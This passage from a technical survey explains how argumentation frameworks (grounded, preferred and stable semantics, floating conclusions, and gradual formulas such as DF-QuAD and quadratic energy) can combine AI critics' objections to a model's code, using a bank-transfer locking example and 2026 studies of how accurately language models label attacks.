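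Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the arguments were correct. They compare their evaluation to testing a constraint solver without checking whether its constraints are right. This is a fair way to test the solver, but it does not show whether the accepted requirements would make a good self-driving car. ArgRE's accepted requirements covered 84.7% of the relevant regulatory clauses, compared with 98.2% for the version without argumentation, although the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stricter acceptance, which excludes some requirements that would have met a clause.

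### Attacks from a model's judgement or from credibility

In *Rashomon Memory*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) rely entirely on language models to identify the attacks. Their system stores a company's dealings with a client from three perspectives: relationship strategy, risk management and financial planning. When a user asks a question, a language model proposes an interpretation for each perspective and may attack the other interpretations. It returns each attack as an attacker, a target and a written rationale.

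Sadowski and Chudziak tried four questions, which produced zero, two, three and six attacks. When the question was about risk exposure, the risk perspective attacked the financial one on the grounds that lost margin measures performance, not risk. When the question was how to prepare for a quarterly review, every perspective attacked both others. Six attacks is the maximum for three arguments, so the cautious rule accepted none of the arguments, and the system reported the disagreement to the user.

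An attack in Rashomon Memory means that an interpretation would mislead the user in this context, not that it is false. The margin figures could therefore be correct and still be defeated. A developer combining AI critiques should keep this kind of attack separate from factual ones. Otherwise, a critic who considers a bug unimportant could defeat the claim that the bug exists. Sadowski and Chudziak claim only that the design is feasible and leave open how reliable the attacks are. The rationale attached to each arrow is useful because it lets a person check the reason for the attack.

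A developer can also orient attacks with credibility scores, as a system called Qlt-Arg does. When two claims contradict each other, the arrow runs from the more credible claim to the less credible one. This would break the deadlock between Critic 1's analysis and the model's own report that its function is safe. But the scores can't show whether two claims conflict, and if the more credible critic is wrong, no arrow will run from the correct claim to the wrong one.

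A model's own certainty is a weak source for the scores. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, gave models four versions of the same question and asked them to rate their certainty each time. On one dataset, a simple majority vote over the four answers raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average, but weighting the votes by certainty raised it by only 2.4. On another dataset, weighting did slightly better than the simple vote. Alfano and colleagues derive scores from the probabilities a model assigns to words as it generates them. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in its output, which can be high even when a claim is false.

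Using a model to judge which claims attack each other seems the best way to find attacks in critics' text, because fixed rules ignore most of the content and credibility scores apply only once a conflict has been found. When two claims rebut each other, credibility scores can then determine the direction of the attack. It is therefore important that the model labels attacks accurately.

### How accurately models label relations

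The table gives results from studies published in 2026. Some report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with recall (the share of real cases that a labeller finds). F1 always lies between precision and recall.

| Study | Text | Question | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 481 pairs from European Parliament debates | Attack, support or neither? | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% accuracy |
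| Baba and Chudziak | 2,407 pairs from student essays | Attack, support or neither? | Gemini 2.5 models | F1 of 0.427 on attacks |
| Pirozelli and colleagues | Abstracts of medical trials | Are these claims linked? | OpenAI models | F1 of 0.515 |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Online comments (UKP) | For, against or no argument? | GPT-5.2 | 78.0% accuracy |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Debate websites (Args.me) | For or against? | GPT-5.2 | 91.9% accuracy |

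The highest score is for the easiest task, in which Pietroń and colleagues tested whether a model could tell which side of a debate a text was on. Args.me has only two options for this. Such labels are enough for a majority vote, but they don't show which text responds to which.

The parliamentary test is closer to a dispute between critics. Sonnet's 74% is near the human coders' overall agreement of 76.6%, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 between individual coders. Models newer than those in the table may score higher, but when people disagree this much about what counts as an attack, a higher score would partly reflect a better match with one group's habits. Cheaper models did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cunningham and colleagues chose for building their graphs because of its cost, reached 68%.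 A small Llama model fine-tuned by other researchers on eight similar datasets reached only 21%.

Attacks are especially hard to label when they are rare. In Baba and Chudziak's essays, only 42 of the 2,407 pairs were attacks. A labeller that mistook 5% of the other pairs for attacks would add about 118 false attacks to the graph, nearly three for every real one.

Baba and Chudziak also tested whether a debate between models improves the labels. One model argues for the most likely label, another argues for the second most likely, and a third decides. Debating every pair corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. Debating only the 332 pairs the first model was least confident about corrected 84 and made 48 wrong. This selective method produced the 0.427 in the table, compared with 0.412 for a single stronger model. There are so few attacks that a handful of labels could account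 for the difference. Baba and Chudziak also chose the confidence cut-off using the same pairs they tested on.

Errors in splitting the text also cause errors in the links. Pirozelli and colleagues' system scored 0.515 on medical abstracts when given the correct claims, but 0.208 when it had to find the claims itself. On student essays, the score fell from 0.229 to 0.004. The test required an exact match with the human annotators' boundaries, so a claim that was one word too long counted as wrong. A developer could tolerate many of those mismatches, but not a split that separates an objection from its exception.

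*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 46 argumentation tasks from 33 datasets. On the argument-mining tasks, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged an F1 of 0.31 with a plain prompt and 0.37 when told to think step by step. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.35 with a plain prompt. These averages include splitting text into units as well as labelling relations, and both models are small by current standards.

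### Where the labels go wrong

In Pietroń and colleagues' tests on UKP, the most common error was classing a neutral statement as an argument. The topic affected whether the models classed it as support or opposition. On the death penalty, 43.2% of the errors by three leading models came from classing neutral statements as opposition. A labeller biased towards finding criticism might similarly class a critic's neutral description of a program as an attack on it.

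Of all grammatical patterns, the models struggled most with sentences built around "but" or "however". They often inferred the writer's position from the opening concession and missed the main point after it. Reviewers frequently write this way, as in "The proof is careful, but the second lemma assumes its own conclusion." The models also missed criticism in rhetorical questions, and they sometimes reversed a writer's position when an argument began with "it" or "that" referring to an earlier claim. Splitting and rewriting the claims first should help with the concessions and pronouns, if the model doing this reads them correctly.

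Some apparent errors are faults in the datasets. An annotator working with Pietroń and colleagues re-examined 442 comments about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels. The annotator sided with the model in 87 cases and judged the other 355 to be model errors. Nearly half of the 442 were borderline, which suggests that developers should let labellers answer "unclear".

### How errors travel through the graph

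A wrong arrow can change the status of arguments several steps away. Take the chain C → B → A → O, and suppose that each arrow is a real attack with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and that the labeller has missed none. Nothing attacks C, so C is always accepted. The other arguments survive with these probabilities:

B: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
A: 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84
O: 1 − 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.328

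B survives only if C's attack is false. A survives unless B survives and B's attack is real. O is rejected if A survives and A's attack is real, which happens with probability 0.672. If each attack is real with probability 0.9, this probability rises to 0.819.

All three attacks are real with probability only 0.512. The remaining 0.16 comes from cases in which A's attack on O is real but B's attack on A is not. In these cases O is rejected whether or not Critic 3 is right about the lock, so the verdict is correct but part of the explanation is wrong.

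A developer with time to check only one arrow should check A → O. If it is real, the probability that O is rejected rises from 0.672 to 0.84, and if it is false, O is accepted. Confirming C → B raises the probability to 0.8, while confirming B → A lowers it to 0.64, because an attack on A defends O.

Independence is a strong assumption, since one model usually labels every pair and may repeat the same mistake. In this chain, though, the rejection of O holds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, however the errors are related. A developer who does not want to assign probabilities can instead check whether an argument is accepted in every graph that the doubtful arrows allow (necessary acceptance) or only in some (possible acceptance).

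The calculation needs precision on attacks, so the accuracy scores in the table can't be used as estimates of the 0.8. Most pairs are unrelated, so a labeller can be accurate overall and still be wrong about many of the attacks it reports. In the student essays, F1 was 0.427, so precision and recall cannot both have been higher than that. If each arrow in the chain were real with probability 0.43, the rejection of O would hold with a probability of only about 0.32.

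The calculation also assumes that no attack is missing. If the labeller misses C → B, then B defeats A and O is wrongly accepted. If it misses B → A, O is still rejected, but the graph omits the dispute about the lock. Suppose instead that another critic has noted that the caller takes the lock again before the write, and the labeller doesn't mark this as an attack on C, Critic 3's argument. O would then be wrongly rejected even if every arrow in the graph were real.

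False attacks are easier to find than missed ones. A person can read the two claims joined by an arrow, delete the arrow if it is wrong and recompute the result, which takes ArgRE less than a second. To find a missed attack, they have to search the pairs without arrows. There are nine such pairs in the bank transfer and hundreds among thirty objections. A stricter confidence threshold reduces false attacks but causes more missed ones. The search can begin with the unattacked arguments on which the verdict depends. In the bank transfer that means C, and the developer can ask another critic to look for evidence that the lock is still held when the function writes the balance.

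## Computing which arguments survive

Once a developer has a graph of attacks, a short program can label each argument "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) or "undecided". Researchers use several rules for choosing the labels, each called a semantics, which differ in how they treat conflicts that the graph does not resolve.

### The grounded extension

The most cautious semantics accepts an argument only if its defence traces back to arguments that nothing attacks. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, describe the usual algorithm:

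1. Label in every argument that has no attackers.
2. Label out every argument that an in argument attacks.
3. Label in every argument whose attackers are all out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no label changes, then label the remaining arguments undecided.

In the bank transfer example (C → B → A → O), nothing attacks C, Critic 3's argument that the code releases the lock early, so C is in. C attacks B, so B is out. B was A's only attacker, so A is in. A attacks O, so O, the model's claim that its function is safe, is out.

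The in arguments, {C, A}, form the grounded extension. Dung defines it through a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Starting from the empty set gives:

F(∅) = {C}
F({C}) = {C, A}
F({C, A}) = {C, A}

The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Every graph has exactly one, although it may be empty.

### When arguments attack each other

Suppose Critic 2 meant that the caller holds the lock until the write finishes. Critic 3 says the caller releases it before the write, so B and C contradict each other. If neither is stronger, B also attacks C. Every argument now has an attacker, so step 1 labels nothing. The grounded extension is empty and all four arguments are undecided.

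The graph still allows two coherent positions. If Critic 2 is right about the lock, B defeats A and O stands. If Critic 3 is right, C defeats B and A defeats O. Dung's other definitions identify such positions:

- An *admissible* set is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no further arguments can enlarge without making it inadmissible.
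- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. The table applies the definitions to the graph in which B and C attack each other.

| Admissible set | Complete | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| {B} | No, because it defends O | No | No | No |
| {C} | No, because it defends A | No | No | No |
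| {B, O} | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| {C, A} | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Each complete extension corresponds to a labelling of the graph that follows three rules. An argument is "in" exactly when all its attackers are "out", "out" exactly when at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. For the extension {B, O}, B and O are "in", and A and C are "out".

When there are several extensions, a developer needs a policy for deciding which arguments to accept. Credulous acceptance requires an argument to belong to at least one extension, and sceptical acceptance requires it to belong to all of them. Under the preferred semantics, all four arguments in the bank-transfer graph are credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted.

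Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, points out that credulous acceptance can accept both a statement and its negation. Here it accepts both O and A, although A is an argument that O is false. Another policy is to pick one extension and keep it. Horty considers this sensible for a person who has to act, but two people could pick different extensions and reach opposite conclusions. A review system that worked this way could pass the function on one run and reject it on the next.

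For code that moves money, a developer should require sceptical acceptance of O before release. Credulous acceptance is more useful for deciding what to investigate, since an objection in at least one preferred extension has a coherent defence. Comparing the two preferred extensions also shows that the disagreement depends on whether the caller still holds the lock during the write, which someone can check by reading the code.

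### Why graphs without cycles have one answer

In a finite graph without cycles, the choice of semantics does not affect which arguments survive. Dung proves this for a wider class of graphs, but the finite case has a short proof.

If the attack graph is finite and has no cycles, the grounded algorithm labels every argument in or out. To see why, suppose it leaves an argument undecided. None of that argument's attackers is in, or step 2 would have labelled the argument out. The attackers are not all out either, or step 3 would have labelled it in. So at least one attacker is undecided, and by the same reasoning that attacker also has an undecided attacker. Because the graph is finite, a path through these undecided attackers must eventually return to an argument already on it, which makes a cycle.

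The grounded extension therefore attacks every argument outside it, which makes it stable. Every complete extension contains the grounded extension, and none can add an argument that the grounded extension attacks. So the grounded extension is the only complete extension, and also the only preferred and the only stable one.

A developer whose graph has no cycles can therefore use the grounded algorithm and ignore the other semantics. But cycles are likely with AI critics, because two equally strong arguments that rebut each other form a cycle.

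### Self-attacks and odd cycles

An argument can attack itself. Suppose a critic that is itself an AI model writes, "No AI model's claims about this code can be trusted." This argument, X, undermines both the judged model's report that the function is safe and itself. If X is the only objection to O, no semantics accepts O, because only X could defend O against X, and no conflict-free set can contain X. X therefore blocks O even though X can never be accepted. If the critic meant only that the judged model's claims cannot be trusted, X no longer attacks itself, and O is out instead of undecided. The wording of any argument that attacks itself is therefore worth checking.

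Cycles with an odd number of arguments cause a similar problem. Suppose each of three critics says that the next has misread the code, so that K₁ → K₂ → K₃ → K₁. Anyone who accepts K₁ has to defend it against K₃. Only K₂ attacks K₃, but K₁ attacks K₂, so the two can't be accepted together. The same reasoning rules out K₂ and K₃, so the only admissible set is the empty one. With four critics in the ring, there are two preferred extensions, {K₁, K₃} and {K₂, K₄}. It seems arbitrary that one more accusation makes such a difference. Grounded semantics avoids this difference by leaving every argument undecided in both cases.

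Neither the self-attack nor the three-critic ring has a stable extension. Dung argues that this need not mean the graph is wrong. His example is pairing people into couples. The pairings are stable if no two people prefer each other to the partners they have. In a love triangle, where each of three people loves the next, no pairing is stable, so a graph can describe the triangle correctly and still have no stable extension.

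Stable semantics is risky for a practical system. A graph that contains the bank-transfer chain and a separate ring of three critics has no stable extension, even though the ring has nothing to do with O. A program that accepts every argument belonging to all stable extensions will then accept everything, because there is no extension for an argument to be missing from. Preferred extensions avoid this problem, since every graph has at least one. Dung's results also imply that every preferred extension is stable in a finite graph with no odd cycles.

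### Critics who agree for incompatible reasons

Two critics can reject the same output on grounds that cannot both be true. Suppose the only objections to O are these:

D₁: the code releases the lock before the write, so both requests can spend the same £100
D₂: the code never releases the lock, so the second request waits forever

If "safe" means that both requests must also finish, each objection attacks O. The objections also attack each other. The grounded semantics leaves all three arguments undecided. The preferred extensions are {D₁} and {D₂}, and O is out in both.

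"The function is unsafe" is then a floating conclusion, one that every extension supports but through different arguments. Horty traces the term to a 1991 paper by Makinson and Schlechta, who held that a reasoner should accept such conclusions. On their view, any theory that looks for a single set of acceptable arguments, as the grounded semantics does, is mistaken. Matthew Ginsberg's well-known example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans hawks. Doves and hawks are both politically extreme about military force, so Ginsberg concluded that Nixon must be extreme too.

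Horty disagrees, and asks the reader to imagine having two dying parents with half a million dollars each. A yacht is for sale, and reserving it requires a large deposit that the reader will lose without an inheritance. A very reliable brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the reader. An equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the reader. Each letter implies that the reader will inherit half a million dollars. But at least one letter is wrong, and both may be, since the father's money could go to the brother and the mother's to the sister, leaving the reader with nothing.

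Horty needs to show only that the sister's letter makes the reader less confident than the brother's letter alone did, not that the floating conclusion is false. A cautious reasoner could then accept the conclusion given the brother's letter alone but not given both letters. Someone might object that a reader would happily risk a one-dollar deposit. Horty replies that this would mean grading conclusions by how well arguments support them, with floating conclusions graded lower.

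The inference to a floating conclusion resembles reasoning by cases. If D₁ or D₂ is true, and each implies that the function is unsafe, then the function is unsafe. This assumes that D₁ or D₂ is true, but the code could release the lock immediately after the write, in which case both critics are wrong and the function is safe.

Horty's alternative is to accept only the arguments that belong to every extension and the conclusions of those arguments. This blocks the floating conclusion about the function, but not everything that depends on it. Suppose O attacks another argument, R, that the developer should delay the release. D₁ and D₂ each defend R against O, so R belongs to both preferred extensions and passes Horty's test. The grounded semantics leaves R undecided.

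### Replies to Horty

In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken replies that Horty's examples rely on unstated information. In the yacht case, readers assume that people usually tell the truth about their intentions, but not when they have told different people different things. Adding that exception to the graph as an undercutting defeater removes both arguments for the inheritance, so no floating conclusion remains. Where no such exception applies, Prakken sees nothing wrong with accepting the floating conclusion. His example is Brygt Rykkje, who has a Norwegian name but was born in Holland, and who probably likes ice skating whether he is Norwegian or Dutch.

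*On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) compares ten examples and proposes accepting floating conclusions by default, with two exceptions. The first is when the truth could lie between the conflicting claims and the conclusion would not hold in that case. If Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow, the cup might be orange, so it would be wrong to conclude that it is a primary colour. But it would be reasonable to conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue, because that is also true of orange. The second exception is when the conflict discredits the sources. If one witness says Peter killed the victim with a knife and another says he used a gun, a listener may doubt that either saw the killing.

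These exceptions fit people's intuitions about the examples, but Schuster and colleagues collected those intuitions informally, mostly from academics. Unlike Ginsberg, they also count Nixon among the cases to reject, because being both a Quaker and a Republican might make someone moderate.

Both exceptions apply to D₁ and D₂. Releasing the lock at the right time falls between releasing it too early and never releasing it, and would make the function safe. The critics also describe the same code in incompatible ways, so at least one has misread it. By contrast, suppose one critic says that a database query takes 40 seconds, another says it takes 60, and the limit is 10. Any time between 40 and 60 seconds also exceeds the limit, so the developer can accept that the query is too slow unless there is reason to distrust both measurements.

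The value of such agreement also depends on how often critics object to correct work. Suppose half of all functions like this one are safe, a quarter release the lock early and a quarter never release it. Given a faulty function, a critic names the fault with probability 0.8, names the other fault with probability 0.1 and passes the function with probability 0.1. When the function is safe, false objections are equally likely to name either fault. If the critics' errors are independent, the function is unsafe with the following probabilities.

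| What the critics report | Critics object to 20% of safe functions | Critics object to 60% of safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| One critic reports an early release | 82% | 60% |
| Two critics both report an early release | 97% | 78% |
| One reports an early release, the other no release | 89% | 47% |

The second objection raises the probability when the critics are more accurate, even though it contradicts the first, but lowers it to just below the developer's initial 50% when they are less accurate. *RTLReviewBench* found that models routinely rejected correct hardware designs, so the right-hand column may be closer to some real critics.

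Two critics who give incompatible reasons should therefore not count as agreeing in the same way as two critics who report the same fault. A developer can look for a reason that both accept. For example, if both have seen a test in which the account is overdrawn and disagree only about the cause, the test supports the verdict without relying on either explanation.

### Collective defeat

Pollock's principle of collective defeat is similarly cautious. As Doerpmund (2013) describes it in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, if a reasoner has equally good, independent reasons for each of several statements that cannot all be true, and removing any one statement would end the conflict, then none of them is justified. For the lock, this means that neither D₁ nor D₂ is justified, which matches the grounded semantics.

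The standard example of collective defeat is a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but the belief that every ticket will lose contradicts the fact that one will win. We have no reason to doubt one ticket's loss more than another's, so under collective defeat we can't conclude that any particular ticket will lose.

Collective defeat causes trouble when a reasoner expects to have made some mistakes. In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every statement in their book but also believes, from experience, that the book contains an error. These beliefs cannot all be true, so the principle seems to require the author to give up every statement. A critic that returns many objections creates the same problem. If each of thirty objections is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong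 is 79%. Adding "at least one of these is wrong" to the graph as an argument as strong as the objections could leave all thirty undecided.

Pollock argues that the statements affect one another differently in the two cases. Learning that one ticket lost makes each remaining ticket more likely to win, whereas learning that one statement in the book is true makes it less likely that the book contains an error. This undercuts the author's reason for expecting an error, so the author can keep believing the statements.

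Doerpmund objects that this test does not always separate the cases. In a lottery where every hundredth draw has no winning ticket, learning that one ticket lost still makes the others more likely to win, as in an ordinary lottery. But if all the tickets except one have lost, the draw probably had no winner. This undercuts the reason for believing that there was one, as in the preface case.

When a critic gives a list of objections, its general error rate belongs in the graph only if it bears on a particular objection. Otherwise, the rate is a reason to check the list, but it doesn't show which objection to drop.

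### How hard the computation is

The grounded extension is easy to compute. For each argument, a program can store the number of attackers it has not yet labelled "out" and subtract one whenever it labels another attacker "out". It processes each attack only a fixed number of times, so the running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

The other semantics can be much harder to compute because they may have many extensions. If thirty objections form fifteen separate pairs, and the two in each pair attack each other, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 preferred extensions. The table gives the worst-case complexity of the main questions.

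| Question about an argument or graph | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the graph have a stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is the argument in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |

A program can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer to an NP-complete question, but every known exact method can take exponential time to find one. Here the proposed answer is an admissible set containing the argument, which is enough because every admissible set can be enlarged to a preferred extension.

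Finding such a set is hard, as a translation from logical formulas made of clauses, such as (p or q) and (not p or q), shows. The translation creates an argument for each of p, not-p, q and not-q, and each attacks its opposite. It also creates an argument for each clause, which every statement in the clause attacks, and an argument φ, which every clause attacks. An admissible set that contains φ must attack every clause without containing both a statement and its opposite. Such a set exists exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, so a fast method for credulous acceptance would also quickly determine whether any formula of this kind can be satisfied.

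Sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics is believed to be harder still. To show that an argument is not sceptically accepted, a program has to find a preferred extension that omits it, which includes checking that no larger admissible set contains that extension.

These are worst cases, and graphs of AI critiques are usually small. Li and colleagues' randomly generated graphs of 6 to 25 arguments had an average of 1.4 preferred extensions. A solver can also compute the grounded extension first and search only among the arguments it leaves undecided.

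### Language models as solvers

A developer could give the graph to a language model and ask which arguments survive. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,000 graphs. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o found the exact grounded extension for 54% of the graphs, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 found it for 31%. After training on 60,000 graphs with worked solutions, the Qwen model reached 97%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18% to 95%.

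The trained models were less reliable on graphs larger than those in their training data. With 26 to 35 arguments, Qwen's accuracy fell to 85% and Llama's to 80%. Versions trained on answers without the intermediate steps scored 68% and 58%, respectively. The models' mistakes included adding attacks that were not in the graph, losing labels they had already assigned, and stopping too early. In the bank transfer example, stopping after the first round would leave O undecided when it should be out.

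Models have improved since then, but *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) found that they still make mistakes on harder problems. Its 1,440 problems use ASPIC+, the framework for structured arguments, and cover twelve tasks, such as finding why an argument fails or adding an argument that changes the outcome. The best model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely. The study did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

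In one of the tasks, the model must determine the status of several claims under the grounded semantics. This is harder than Li and colleagues' test because the model has to build the arguments before it can evaluate them. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 88.7 out of 100 for partial correctness but got every status right in only 35.8% of problems. On the hardest third, it averaged 84.5 for partial correctness but got every status right in only 10%. Mistakes were more common for claims with long derivations and for claims whose correct status was undecided. Partial accuracy is not much use to a developer who needs the status of one particular claim, since a wrong label early in a chain can reverse every label after it.

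Training also helped less with this kind of work than with constructing arguments. When Deveci and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on newly generated problems, its success rate on the six construction tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the six analysis tasks, which include determining the status of claims, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

The order in which a model reads the arguments may matter too. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models general rules about invented objects, then added facts one at a time and asked after each whether a conclusion still held. On one type of problem, once GPT-5.1 had accepted a conclusion, it answered correctly after about 97% of supporting facts but only 3.5% of defeating facts. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer for only 20.3%. Extended thinking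 almost removed the gap for Qwen3-32B. These problems did not use attack graphs, but a model that reads an output before its critiques could make the same error and keep O after accepting a sound objection to it.

A separate solver avoids these problems because its result depends only on the arguments and attacks, not their order. It is also easier to verify. Deveci and colleagues compared their solver with a second, independently written one on 11,400 problem states, and the two agreed on every grounded status. If a solver's verdict is wrong, the developer can look for the mistake in the graph, whereas with a model the mistake could be in the graph, the computation or both.

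If a model proposes labels, a program can check them against the three labelling rules by looking at each argument's attackers. Labels can pass this check without being the grounded ones. For example, when B and C attack each other, a model could label B and O "in" and C and A "out", and every label would follow the rules. The developer would then see O as accepted, although the grounded semantics leaves it undecided. Computing the grounded labels directly is just as easy, so there is little reason to ask a model for them.

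## Graded strengths in place of acceptance

Labelling every argument in, out or undecided gives a developer few distinctions. If ten objections survive, the labels do not show which to look at first. If two critics contradict each other and nobody has ranked them, both stay undecided, even when one cites a failing test and the other only an impression. Some systems therefore give each argument a numerical strength, usually between 0 and 1. A rule for calculating these strengths is called a gradual semantics.

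Many AI systems that do this use a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which adds two things to Dung's pair. In the notation used for Dung's frameworks, it consists of four parts:

(AR, attacks, supports, b)

Here, supports is a second set of ordered pairs, where (X, Y) means that X supports Y, and b gives each argument X a base strength b(X) between 0 and 1. The semantics uses the attacks and supports to compute a final strength s(X) from b(X).

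Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, suggests basing an argument's base strength on the reputation of its source, the source's past success rate, or the number of likes a post receives. For an AI critic, a developer could use the share of its past objections that proved correct. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, instead have a model score each argument. Their system, Qnt-Arg, gives the claim under examination a base strength of either 0.5 or a model's own estimate, and accepts the claim if its final strength is at least 0.5.

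### Two formulas

Antonio Rago and colleagues published the DF-QuAD formula in 2016. As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets it out, DF-QuAD first combines all of X's attackers into one attacking force and all of its supporters into one supporting force:

F⁻ = 1 − the product of (1 − s(Y)) over all attackers Y
F⁺ = 1 − the product of (1 − s(Z)) over all supporters Z

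A force is 0 if there is nothing to combine. The larger force then moves X away from its base strength:

s(X) = b(X) × (1 − (F⁻ − F⁺)) if F⁻ ≥ F⁺
s(X) = b(X) + (1 − b(X)) × (F⁺ − F⁻) if F⁺ > F⁻

DF stands for "discontinuity-free". *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses an earlier formula, QuAD, whose results make sudden jumps. If an argument has a base strength of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.5, QuAD gives it 0.25. Adding a supporter of strength 0 raises that to 0.375 under QuAD but leaves it at 0.25 under DF-QuAD.

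Potyka's quadratic energy formula, which *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) gives alongside DF-QuAD, adds strengths instead of multiplying:

E = the sum of the supporters' strengths − the sum of the attackers' strengths
h = E² / (1 + E²)
s(X) = b(X) × (1 − h) if E ≤ 0
s(X) = b(X) + (1 − b(X)) × h if E > 0

Because of the squaring in quadratic energy, one weak attack has little effect. A single attacker of strength 0.1 removes 10% of an argument's base strength under DF-QuAD but only 1% under quadratic energy. Ten such attackers remove 65% under DF-QuAD and 50% under quadratic energy.

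If an argument has no supporters and keeps gaining attackers, both formulas push its strength towards 0. Potyka considers this desirable, and calls a semantics open-minded if enough evidence can move an argument's strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. In Potyka's example, the argument and its attackers all have base strengths of 0.9. Quadratic energy gives the argument a strength of about 0.5 with one attacker and about 0.01 with ten, while DF-QuAD gives it 0.09 with one. But if the argument also has a supporter of strength 1, no number of attackers can take it below its base strength under DF-QuAD. Developers should therefore be wary of giving any argument a base strength of exactly 1.

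A program can compute every strength in one pass if the graph has no cycles. Otherwise, it has to update the strengths repeatedly, and they may never settle. Suppose two arguments with base strengths of 1 attack each other. Under DF-QuAD, both strengths start at 1, fall to 0 because each attacker is at 1, return to 1 because each attacker is at 0, and so on. Potyka's remedy moves each strength only a small step at a time, which brings both to 0.5 here. Potyka knew of no graph on which this remedy fails, but had no general proof that it works.

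### The bank transfer in numbers

Consider the bank transfer before Critic 3 joins, when the graph is B → A → O. Critic 2's lock (B) answers Critic 1's objection (A), so the grounded semantics accepts O, the claim that the function is safe. If all three base strengths are 0.5, DF-QuAD gives:

B: 0.5
A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
O: 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375

Quadratic energy gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.431. With a threshold of 0.5, O fails under both formulas. It could not have passed, because any attacker with a strength above 0 pushes an argument without supporters below its base strength. Under DF-QuAD, O would need a base strength of at least two-thirds to pass despite an objection that Critic 2 has already answered.

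The two methods disagree because the grounded semantics takes the arguments as given and determines which of them stand, while a base strength of 0.5 expresses doubt about each argument before anyone attacks it. In this graph, DF-QuAD's result can be interpreted exactly as a probability. If each argument is sound with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the grounded semantics is applied only to the sound ones, it accepts O with probability 0.375. If all the base strengths are 1, DF-QuAD gives B 1, A 0 and O 1, which matches the grounded result. Quadratic energy gives 1, 0.5 and 0.8, so even a reply with strength 1 only halves the objection's strength.

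Critic 3's argument that the code releases the lock early (C) reverses the grounded verdict but barely changes O's score. With a base strength of 0.5 for C, the score falls from 0.375 to 0.313 under DF-QuAD and from 0.431 to 0.422 under quadratic energy. A developer who looks only at the score could easily miss the argument that decides the verdict.

### When critics repeat an objection

Suppose three critics make Critic 1's objection, and Critic 2's reply attacks each copy. The table shows O's final strength as the number of copies grows, with all base strengths still 0.5.

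| Copies of A | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.431 | Accepted |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.205 | Accepted |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.029 | Accepted |

With either formula, a developer could push O's score close to 0 just by running more critics, even though the lock is an equally good answer to every copy.

Whether repetition should count depends on what is in dispute. Critic 2 already accepts the observation behind A, that the function itself takes no lock, so further reports of it add nothing. DF-QuAD lowers O anyway because it treats the reply as succeeding or failing against each copy separately. But a sound reply defeats all the copies together. With that correction, the probability of accepting O with three copies is 0.281 if the copies are otherwise independent, and 0.375 if they are really one argument. DF-QuAD's 0.211 is too low in both cases.

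Repetition is more useful when it concerns a disputed fact. If three critics read the calling code separately and all report that it releases the lock early, their agreement is evidence for C. The developer can merge the reports into one argument and raise its base strength, though not by much if the critics tend to make the same mistakes.

A developer can also choose a semantics by how much the number of arguments should matter. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a card-based semantics, which puts the number of attackers ahead of their quality, and a max-based one, which does the reverse. Potyka and Booth, in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, look for a compromise. They object that under existing open-minded semantics, enough very weak arguments can overturn any initial belief. For example, many reviews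 calling a film's acting okay should not lead to the conclusion that it was great.

They propose limiting an argument's movement by the strength of its strongest attacker or supporter. They list DF-QuAD among the semantics that already have such a limit, but this is a mistake: three attackers of strength 0.25 have a combined force of 0.578. Their new semantics, CRC, does have the limit. It replaces the difference F⁺ − F⁻ in DF-QuAD with

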